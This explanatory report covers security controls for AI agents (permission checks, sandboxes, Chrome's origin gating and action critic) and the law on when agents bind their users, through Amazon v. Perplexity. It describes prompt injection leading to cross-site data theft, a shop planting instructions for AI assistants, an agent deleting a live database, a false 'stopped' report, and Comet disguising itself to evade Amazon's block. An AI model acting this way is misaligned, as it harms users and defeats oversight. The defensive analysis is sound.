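The paper searches agents' documentation, source code and the research literature for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, in 19 groups such as files, scheduling and networking. It counts a protection as enforced only if it meets the three reference-monitor requirements from Anderson's 1972 study. A rule that exists only as text in the model's instructions meets none of them.

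| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Carried over essentially intact | 11 |
| Degraded | Agents have the function, but the safeguard relies on the model's cooperation or has gaps | 26 |
| Mutated | Present, but it works differently, so the usual security reasoning does not apply | 14 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 |

These four counts add up to 116. The study also has a fifth label, novel, for nine problems specific to agents. One is that an agent's tokens, the units of text its user pays for, are both a computing resource and a cost.

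Seven of the 11 mechanisms that carried over are functions. Only four are protections, and all of them are at the boundary between the agent and its host machine. The missing mechanisms are mostly protections, such as separate privilege levels, limits on resource use, and a log that the agent cannot alter. The study excluded sandboxes around the whole agent, so the count of 65 does not mean that agents run without any protection. It also does not mean that the missing mechanisms cannot be built.

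Li and colleagues reached their verdicts on 84 of the 116 mechanisms by reasoning from documentation and design. They tested 25 in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, choosing mostly cases where documentation could not show whether code enforced a limit. Each run used a fresh container with no route to the internet, and all three agents used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

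Some runs replaced the model with a script that issued the agent's own tool calls. This showed whether the surrounding software would block an action regardless of what a model chose. Other runs left the choice to the real model, and the researchers repeated each of these five times. They judged the results from the state of the container afterwards, not from the agent's report.

The experiments matched the analysis for 16 of the 25 mechanisms, gave a more precise description for 7, and changed the verdict from missing to degraded for 2. If the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, about 7 more would change from missing to degraded, and half of the 116 would still be rated missing.

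The main finding on permissions is that individual tools checked access, with no check covering the whole process, so a limit enforced by one tool did not necessarily apply to the agent's other tools. A company that reads "the file tool refuses to write outside this folder" might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent cannot write outside it. Codex's default mode did better because it uses a kernel sandbox, consistent with OpenAI's documentation, whereas Claude Code's default mode relied on an approval prompt.

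Sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. In all 45 runs across the three agents and their permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder exactly when its parent could. This violates the rule that authority should narrow as it passes down a chain. If the purchasing agent hands price comparison to a sub-agent, the company has to restrict that sub-agent explicitly.

All three agents also resumed a saved session without verifying that its contents were genuine. In Claude Code, the command to stop a task reported success while the task's process kept running. The agents had no trustworthy clock, because the date reaches the model as text. In all 15 relevant runs, they accepted a time from a tool without checking a second source. For the printer, ordinary software outside the model should therefore check whether the Friday deadline has passed.

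The real model sometimes behaved well even when no mechanism required it to. For example, in all 99 valid runs it preserved a change that another program had made to the same file, although most of the tools involved did not check for such changes. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it does not guarantee that another model, or the same model reading a hostile document, would do the same.

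The results apply to Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 in non-interactive runs. Even when all five runs gave the same outcome, Li and colleagues calculate that its true rate could be as low as 57% at the 95% confidence level. They did not measure how often attacks succeed, so the study is better evidence of where these products place their checks than of how much danger a typical user faces.

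### The same-origin policy

A browser has its own sandbox, designed to isolate websites from each other. Its central rule, the same-origin policy, prevents code from one origin from reading or changing a page from another unless the second site allows it. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a site name and a port, such as `https://shop.example` on the standard port. If the office manager has the bank and an unfamiliar printer shop open in two tabs, the shop's code cannot read the bank balance or use the bank's stored login data.

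After the manager signs in, the bank's site usually stores a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that the bank can recognise the session. Anyone who could act freely inside that session could do much of what the manager can do, so the same-origin policy keeps other websites out of it.

The policy separates websites from each other, but it does not restrict the user. A person can read an account number in one tab and type it into another, and the browser is designed on the assumption that they meant to. An agent working in the manager's browser can likewise read several signed-in sites and carry information between them, even though the sites' code remains separated. Unlike the manager, it may mistake text on one page for an instruction about another.

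In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They found that in several of them, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. On one browser, they demonstrated a complete theft of data between sites, using test pages and no real users' data. In three others, including Chrome with Gemini, they found the conditions such an attack needs but did not demonstrate a complete one.

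The browsers differed mainly in how much they let the agent do. The most restrictive gave the agent limited information about a page in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive let it use the browser much as a person would. An agent in one of the most restrictive browsers could summarise the printer's product page but might not be able to order the printer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be cautious and call for browser designs that do not rely only on the model or on the user's attention. Their results describe the versions available at the start of 2026, and these products change quickly.

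### Google's controls for agents in Chrome

Google published its design shortly before those tests. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how to extend the same-origin idea to the agent. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins and divides them into two sets. The agent may read pages from the first set, and may read, click and type on pages from the second. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so a page cannot directly cause it to add another origin.

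For the printer, the first set might include a review site and the second the shop. The bank and the company's webmail would be in neither set, even if the manager were signed in to both sites. If the shop's page contained an instruction to copy a message from the webmail, the browser could block this without checking whether the instruction was malicious. But the shop has to be in the second set, because the agent must click there to order anything.

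Chrome's first version was simpler than this design and tracked only the sites on which the agent could act. Parker expected Google to adjust the system after seeing how it affected real tasks.

Another component, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page, which protects it from instructions planted in the page. This could also hide useful information. If the page explains the ink subscription but the description of the proposed click does not, the critic may not veto the purchase of a printer. The page might still influence the critic indirectly, because the agent that writes the proposal has read the page.

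Chrome requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites, and before it signs in with a saved password, which Chrome does not expose to the model. According to Parker, the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

The word "try" matters because Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, states only that the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction. The page also lists placing an order without the user's permission among the agent's possible mistakes. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) tells business customers that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Companies would be safer basing their plans on the help page's weaker wording.

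If the pause works, the manager sees the shop's checkout page and may notice the $15 monthly charge, depending on whether the page displays it clearly and the manager reads it. Google also asks the user to review the agent's plan before the task starts, but this helps less because a plan to find and order a printer under $300 may not include a subscription the agent hasn't found yet.

Only the limits on origins resemble an ordinary sandbox. The critic and the purchase confirmation evaluate particular actions, so they are closer to a software permission check built into the browser. They have more information than a kernel does about what an action means, but they can misinterpret it.

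By December 2026 Google had extended the feature, called auto browse, from its two most expensive AI subscriptions to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India, McNeal (2026) reports in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. Sood (2026) reports in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that Google had also connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, another of its agents, which can use a person's signed-in accounts with permission and needs approval for sensitive actions.

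The progress of the security design is less clear. In August, Berschadski described limits on the sites an agent may use and a record in the browser history of the pages it visited, but did not distinguish between reading and acting. Chrome may therefore still lack the separate reading limit that Parker described. In November, Google proposed restricted sessions in which agents would need permission to navigate, click or run scripts, according to *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026), a report from the Spanish news site Qué!. The proposal does not show that users have this protection yet.

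### The gap between a system call and its meaning

Suppose the agent can order the printer with or without the ink. A simplified record of what the kernel handles might look like this, with invented figures:

```
               printer only        printer with ink
connect to     shop, port 443      shop, port 443
send           1,840 bytes         1,868 bytes
receive        5,210 bytes         5,304 bytes
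write file     receipt.pdf         receipt.pdf
```

The first order costs $280 and the second commits the company to $460. The kernel receives the same kinds of request in both cases, to the same destination and from the same account. The contents are encrypted, and the small difference in length could come from something else, such as a longer delivery address, so a sandbox that allows one order will also allow the other.

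UT Austin gives a similar example, in which a program grades students' work and sends the results to Canvas, an online course management system. The kernel can control whether the program connects to Canvas, but it "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one". The program could therefore harm a student over a permitted connection by sending a 60 when the student earned a 90.

The lecture assigns this problem to a different layer. Operating-system isolation limits what running code can see and how much memory or processor time it can use. The grading program needs a further control over which grades leave the system. Reading a course page and publishing a grade are both network traffic to the kernel, but the lecture classifies actions by their consequences, so reading the page can be automatic while publishing the grade needs a person's approval of the exact change.

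A sandbox can enforce a rule about what an action means when the permitted and forbidden actions use different resources. In the Replit case, the agent was supposed to leave the live database alone. If the live and test databases had separate addresses, a sandbox that blocked the live one would have prevented the deletion without interpreting the command. The company can keep its agent away from payroll because payroll is in a separate folder. The two printer orders go to the same shop through the same login, so a sandbox can't allow one and block the other.

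The company could add a network proxy that decrypts the traffic, parses the shop's order format, calculates the total and holds any order above $300. The proxy would then be performing a software permission check, and it would depend on accurate data from the shop just as other such checks do.

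## When does an agent's action legally bind the person or company behind it?

Suppose the company refuses to pay for the ink. The order came from the company's own account, but the company's instruction never mentioned ink. The permission check and the sandbox can't settle this dispute, because they enforce rules that the company or its suppliers chose and the shop never agreed to. A court would ask about legal authority, which is the power to change a principal's legal position by acting for it. Most of the relevant law is older than AI agents. Courts developed agency law for human representatives, and legislatures later added statutes on electronic contracts.

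### Actual and apparent authority

American courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which summarizes court-made law but is not itself a statute. Under the definitions in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship requires both the principal and the agent to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

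An agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it, based on what the principal has said or done. A sincere but unreasonable belief is not enough. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who receives a document at 3 p.m. and must get it to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss mentions no method or budget, and the assistant chooses FedEx for $150, although UPS would cost $100 and the postal service $75. Implied authority is the part of actual authority that covers details the principal left open. It probably covered this choice, because the job was urgent and FedEx is a common option. If the boss had set a $100 limit, the assistant would have a much weaker claim to authority.

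Apparent authority exists if an outside party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances do not count. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), describes two American cases with opposite results.

In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with a Recovery Express email address bought scrap railcars, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had let him use its office and email but given him no formal position. The court ruled for Recovery Express because an email address does not show a seller what its holder may buy.

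In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company's agent hired singers for recitals. The company had told the agent to make their pay depend on each recital's revenue, but the agent promised to pay them regardless. The court held the company to that promise, because unconditional pay was standard for recitals and the singers did not know about the restriction.

A private limit on an agent may therefore have no effect on an outsider who had no reason to know about it. Similarly, if a principal withdraws permission, apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized, even if actual authority has already ended. A company can suspend an agent's software credentials in seconds, but a regular supplier may still be entitled to rely on the old arrangement until it learns of the change.

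Separate rules cover wrongs such as negligence. An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work, but not an independent course of conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, which has the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority from the start.

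### Why the law treats a program as an instrument

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because only a person can be one. Companies and governments count as persons, but a program does not, because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. DeMott compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, all instruments of whoever uses them. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement to the same effect.

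This may leave the user with fewer defences than an employer has. An employer can escape liability for what an employee does while pursuing personal business. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not like such an employee, even if nobody foresaw the malfunction, so the user remains responsible. By the same reasoning, the company could not easily argue that its software exceeded its authority by ordering ink, because the order would be the company's own act, much as if the office manager had clicked the wrong button.

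DeMott wrote about programs that operate within preset constraints. An AI agent that chooses its own steps is less like a simple tool. Powell, in an article on AI and legal personhood, expects truly autonomous systems to test traditional agency law. Some scholars would recognise sophisticated programs as legal agents, partly so that people who deal with them can rely on settled law. Desai and Riedl oppose legal personhood for software because it could shield the companies behind the software from liability.

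### Agency law as a design specification

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, instead treat agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and then look for technical ways to do both. For example, a human agent has a duty to stay within the authority the principal gave. Much of the control that keeps a software agent within its authority can come from application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to request services from each other, since an agent can't buy from a shop whose API rejects the request.

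Desai and Riedl would also aim to train AI models to follow the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first. Agents should explain their actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes. Human agents sometimes conceal whom they represent, but Desai and Riedl think technical systems could reliably show outsiders who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends.

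The main objection to applying agency law to software is that this law depends on consent and on fear of the consequences. A human agent agrees to serve, and one who exceeds the agreed authority may lose pay, go without reimbursement or become personally liable for the deal. Software does not consent and has nothing to lose. Desai and Riedl accept this objection and therefore apply agency law only by analogy.

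The analogy still does not settle who should pay. A human buyer who ordered the ink without authority might have to cover the $180. Since the software has no money, the company, the shop or the software's vendor must bear the cost, and a design specification does not determine which. APIs also offer limited protection, because the shop designs its own interface and has little reason to refuse a profitable subscription.

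### Rules for contracts formed by software

In most of the United States, the company could not avoid the contract by arguing that no human agreed to the subscription. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under section 14 of the Act, quoted here from the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract.

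Under Section 14, other law determines the terms of the contract, so the company could still argue that it made a mistake or that the shop's checkout page was misleading.

Section 10 of the Act deals with changes and errors in electronic messages between the parties:

- *Agreed security procedures.* The parties may have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If one party followed it and the other did not, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other would otherwise have caught.
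- *Mistakes by individuals.* A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid its effect if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly notify the other party, take reasonable steps to return whatever arrived, and not have benefited from it.
- *Everything else.* The parties' contract and other law apply, including the general law of mistake.

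The rule for individuals would cover an office manager who typed 10 printers instead of 1 into an automated order form with no confirmation page. It does not cover the ink order, because the company's own software made the mistake. The order also reached the shop exactly as the agent sent it. The company would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake, which helps more if the shop had reason to know about the mistake.

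In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The text, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, has no legal force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, and an unexpected result alone does not change this.

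Article 8, which countries may choose to leave out, protects users from some unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party may not rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

1. The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the agent had ordered 1,000 printers for a small office, both conditions might hold. The ink subscription is a harder case, because shops often sell printers with ink plans and this shop did not know about the manager's instruction. The company's argument would be stronger if the shop had planted a line telling AI assistants that the plan was required, because the shop would then have reason to suspect the buyer did not expect the subscription.

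Businesses can also set their own rules by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose. As of May 2026, the European Law Institute had not yet approved them.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and a later ruling

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. The chatbot also linked to a page that contradicted its advice, according to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. Law360's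 *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

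The decision fits the view that software is its user's instrument, but it concerned information carelessly given to a customer, and the damages did not depend on whether the chatbot could commit the airline to a fare. It is therefore better evidence that a company can't shift blame to its software than that every purchase by an AI agent binds its user.

The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, also treated an AI agent as its user's tool in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an August 2026 ruling on computer-access law. Wu reports that the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the help of Perplexity's shopping assistant. The court relied on the fact that the assistant runs in the browser on the user's own machine. The ruling did not address who must pay for an unwanted order.

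### When software permission and legal authority differ

A permission check can allow an act the company never authorised, or block one it did authorise. Three of the cases below come from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026). The $50 transfer comes from Fernandez's demonstration.

| | The company or user had authorised the act | The company had not authorised the act |
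|---|---|---|
| Software allows it | An insurer's agent approves a $4,800 claim under a rule that lets it approve claims below $5,000 | A junior underwriter approves cover for an $8.2 million property, which requires a senior underwriter |
| Software stops it | A check refuses a $50 transfer to a savings account after two attempted thefts | A check refuses to issue a policy in a class of insurance that lacks a required filing |

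In the underwriting example, software finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines in an application for commercial property insurance. An AI agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. A junior underwriter reads the summary and approves. The system accepts the approval because the underwriter has access to the approval tool, but the insurer's rules require a senior underwriter to approve a policy for a property of that value. Bhadane and colleagues call the missing element "standing", meaning that this person may take this action in this case.

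Without standing, the junior underwriter probably had no actual authority, but the policy might still bind the insurer. Customers may not know about the insurer's internal limits on someone it presents as an underwriter, so they might be able to rely on apparent authority, as in *Kidd*.

Authority can also change between approval and action. For example, the insurer's agent might approve the $4,800 claim before a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The claim now needs senior approval, even though the earlier approval is still on file. Similarly, under agency law, actual authority ends once the agent should realise that the principal would no longer agree.

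Bhadane and colleagues propose a system that, like UT Austin's design, checks just before an action whether its approval still holds. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it identified 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions in time and took steps to remedy the other, which had already gone through. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so the test illustrates how the mechanism works but does not show that it is better than other systems that check before acting.

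### Does the ink subscription bind the company?

If a human employee had placed the printer order, the first issue would be whether the manager's instruction covered the subscription. The employee could argue that a printer needs ink and that the $300 limit applied only to the printer. But the total was well above the only figure the manager gave, and the subscription turned a single purchase into a year-long commitment. DeMott notes in *Ratification* that a principal's past acceptance of similar acts helps show what an agent could reasonably believe. So unless the company had paid for such plans before, the subscription was probably outside the employee's actual authority.

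The shop would still have a good claim based on apparent authority. It did not know about the $300 limit, and the company had given the employee a login to an account for ordering goods. That login is a more specific sign of authority than the email address in *CSX*, and one printer and some ink is an ordinary order for such an account. The claim would be weaker if the order were for thirty printers, or if the shop had received the spending limit with the order.

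With an AI agent, the shop may not need to prove apparent authority. If the software is the company's instrument, the company itself placed the order. The company would then need another defence, such as mistake, a misleading checkout page or, in a country that has enacted it, Article 8 of the Model Law. In most of the United States, the subscription would probably bind the company unless one of those defences succeeded. This is less certain than for a simple ordering program, because the instrument rule developed before software could choose its own steps. Whether the company can recover an unwanted payment is a separate question.

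Even if the subscription did not bind the company at first, keeping the ink might ratify it. In the United States, ratification requires knowledge of all material facts, but a court can infer consent from a decision to keep the benefit. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. If staff unpack the printer without knowing about the subscription, the company has not ratified it. If the accounts department then notices the monthly charge and staff keep using the ink, ratification becomes much more likely.

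If the shop sold the printer and the ink subscription as one deal, the company usually can't keep the printer and reject the ink. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, which reproduces a California jury instruction and its supporting cases, includes the rule that a principal cannot split a transaction in this way. A company that wants to cancel should notify the shop promptly, leave the ink unused and offer to return the printer too. If the printer and the subscription were separate contracts, keeping the printer would be much weaker evidence that the company had accepted the ink.

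Ratification may not apply to software. The Restatement defines it as affirming an act "done by another", according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, and a program is not another person. If a court saw the order as the company's own act, the company would have nothing to ratify. But the court could reach a similar result by treating the company's continued use of the ink as evidence that it had accepted the contract.

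The rules on ratification also differ between countries. The table is based on DeMott's comparison from about 2009 and uses the printer order as the example.

| Question | How the answer varies |
|---|---|
| Can a court infer ratification from the company's conduct? | In the United States, keeping a benefit can be enough. In South Africa, ratification must be the only reasonable explanation. |
| Can the company accept only part of the deal? | Most of the legal systems compared do not allow this. Under Dutch law, the shop may have to accept it to limit its own losses. |
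| Can the shop demand a decision? | German and Dutch law allow this. In Germany, two weeks of silence after the demand counts as a refusal. |
| Can the shop withdraw before the company ratifies? | It can in the United States, but not in England. |

A company that ignores a German shop's demand for a decision has therefore refused to ratify the order. Belgian law, by contrast, sets no deadline for ratification, and a long silence can count as acceptance.

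## Whose permission does an agent need to use another company's website?

Even if the printer order binds the company, the shop may never have agreed to deal with an AI agent. Suppose the shop's terms of use ban such agents, and it has repeated the ban in writing to the agent's vendor. The shop's server still accepts the company's password, but the vendor may still have broken the law. In the United States, that depends largely on an anti-hacking statute from the 1980s, and on whether the company or the vendor is considered to have accessed the shop's computers.

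### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to stop people from breaking into government computers and computers that held financial or national security data. It now covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every online shop. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, but the victim of a violation can also sue. According to *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a Ninth Circuit opinion, a website owner who sues under the provision most relevant to agents must show that the defendant:

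1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. had no authorisation, or exceeded the access it had,
3. obtained information by doing so,
4. took that information from a computer the Act protects, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

In Amazon's case, the trial judge counted as losses the hours that employees spent building tools to detect and block an agent, so the losses need not come from a bad order.

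The second requirement is difficult to apply when the account holder consents but the website's operator objects. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit sided with Facebook. Power ran a service that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, and with its users' consent, it caused messages to go to their friends on Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. The court held that Power could at first reasonably have taken its users' consent as permission, but that after the letter it needed authorisation from both the users and Facebook.

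The Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence plate database for money, against department policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy restricted only his reasons for using it. On this reading, a person either is or is not entitled to access a system, whatever their purpose. Wu notes that the Court did not decide whether a limit that doesn't depend on credentials, such as a website's terms of use, can make access unauthorised.

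The vendor of the printer agent could cite *Van Buren*, since the company's login gives access to the shop's site, but the shop could cite *Power Ventures*, since it has told the vendor to stay off the site.

### How the Comet assistant shops on Amazon

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser then exchanges data with Amazon through the user's Amazon account.

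Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and repeated this afterwards. The main dispute was over disclosure. Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that disclosed the Assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon block it.

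Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the browser's user-agent string. In October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and demanded that it stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Perplexity described Amazon's legal threats as bullying. Amazon then sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law, arguing that a trespass was no less unlawful for using "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

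On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet off Amazon while the case continued. Chesney considered it a close call but found that Amazon would probably win, because the agent entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The order never took effect because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

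### Why the Ninth Circuit held that the user accessed Amazon

A three-judge panel cancelled the injunction on August 4, 2026, because Amazon was unlikely to meet the first requirement, which was to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The panel therefore did not decide whether a customer's consent outweighs Amazon's refusal.

The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a protected computer, a word that covers people and companies but not software. The panel therefore treated the Assistant as a tool, much as agency law does, and asked who was using it to enter Amazon's servers. Smith, who wrote the opinion, drew on a technical explanation in the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (EFF, 2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed with several allies. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive information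 about a page that the browser has already displayed. The panel held that the customer enters Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity's own precedent was a 2022 trial court ruling about BrandTotal's browser extension, which copied data that Facebook had already sent to users. The panel did not consider that case a perfect match either, because the extension collected data passively and the Assistant appears to do more.

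Courts also interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The panel worried that under Amazon's interpretation, customers might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity access Amazon's website.

The panel's reasoning is less developed on the California law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the browser to open particular Amazon pages. The panel accepted that the California definition of access might be broader, but reached the same result because the user was the person accessing Amazon.

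Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. The company argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Its expert also described security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

### What remains undecided

The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it is a prediction about who will win and not a final judgment. The panel also left several matters open:

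- *Control.* On different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself.
- *Authorisation and loss.* The panel did not reach the other requirements of the Act, so *Power Ventures* still applies to a company that does access a website.
- *Other claims.* Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as tort law, which covers civil wrongs like negligence.
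- *Terms of service.* Amazon can still use its contracts with customers to regulate access.

Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, it argued that a customer may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software then decides to enter Amazon, presents the stored login and clicks through the account. In Amazon's view, such a customer never chose to visit Amazon. The printer order is similar, because the manager asked for a printer without naming a shop. The argument is less convincing if the company gave the agent a login for this shop, because the company then at least chose where the agent could buy.

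The court refused the request on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Constantin says Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. But evidence that the system works differently could also reopen the question of access, because the panel ruled only on the record it had.

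### Should the user's permission be enough?

Amazon argues that website owners should decide whether agents may enter, because they are best placed to guard against an agent's mistakes. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works better for a service that lists a shop's products under its own brand than for software a customer uses to operate an existing account. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature complicates its position because, as Wu points out, the feature sends an agent to other retailers' websites.

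EFF agrees with the panel, on both the law and the technology, that users operate the tool and Perplexity does not access Amazon's servers. This defence works only while the user's machine makes the connection. EFF adds that large companies often use the CFAA to intimidate developers whose tools give people new ways to use websites.

Wu proposes that courts presume, whatever machine is involved, that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's authorisation to enter the website. The website's operator could rebut the presumption by showing that the agent's provider used a particular visit for its own purposes. The proposal borrows from agency law, which limits delegated power to the purpose for which the principal gave it.

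In the printer example, the agent's vendor would inherit the company's right to use the shop's website. If the agent merely misunderstood its task and ordered unwanted ink, the visit would probably not count as hacking under this rule. The vendor would lose this presumed right if it used the company's session to collect the shop's prices for a database it sells to others. A vendor that steers the agent towards ink plans to earn a commission would be harder to classify, because the same visit serves both the company and the vendor.

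A website's operator cannot see what the user asked an agent to do, so it is difficult to show that the agent has strayed from the task. Wu acknowledges this concern but replies that the operator can examine the agent's requests on its own servers and obtain the rest of the evidence through a lawsuit. This may be more practical for a large company such as Amazon than for a small shop.

Wu also argues that disguising the agent should not defeat the presumption. On this view, Amazon's barrier was a contract term written in code, because it targeted the customer's choice of software while the customer's login remained valid. The strongest support comes from *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company used automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited, to download materials for Oracle's licensees. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate the California access law, because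 the licensees were entitled to the materials. However, a rule that protects disguised agents gives websites less information for catching the misuse that Wu thinks should remain punishable.

### The economic case for a right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask which allocation of control would produce the best results, regardless of current law. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges the account holder already has, and no others. The proxy acts under the account holder's identity, and the account holder can revoke the delegation.

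The argument depends on what economists call hold-up. A vendor has to spend money adapting its agent to a website before it knows whether the website's owner will let the agent in. The owner can then threaten to block the agent unless the vendor shares the benefit.

A simplified example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose a purchasing agent would create $150,000 of value and the vendor must first spend $60,000 to develop it. Zhang and Xu assume Shapley bargaining, which pays each party according to its average contribution to the possible coalitions. If the user, vendor and website must all agree, each receives a third:

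vendor's result = $150,000 ÷ 3 − $60,000 = −$10,000

The vendor therefore doesn't build the agent, although it would have created $90,000 more than it cost. If the user has a protected right to delegate and the website's consent is unnecessary, the user and vendor split the value:

vendor's result = $150,000 ÷ 2 − $60,000 = $15,000

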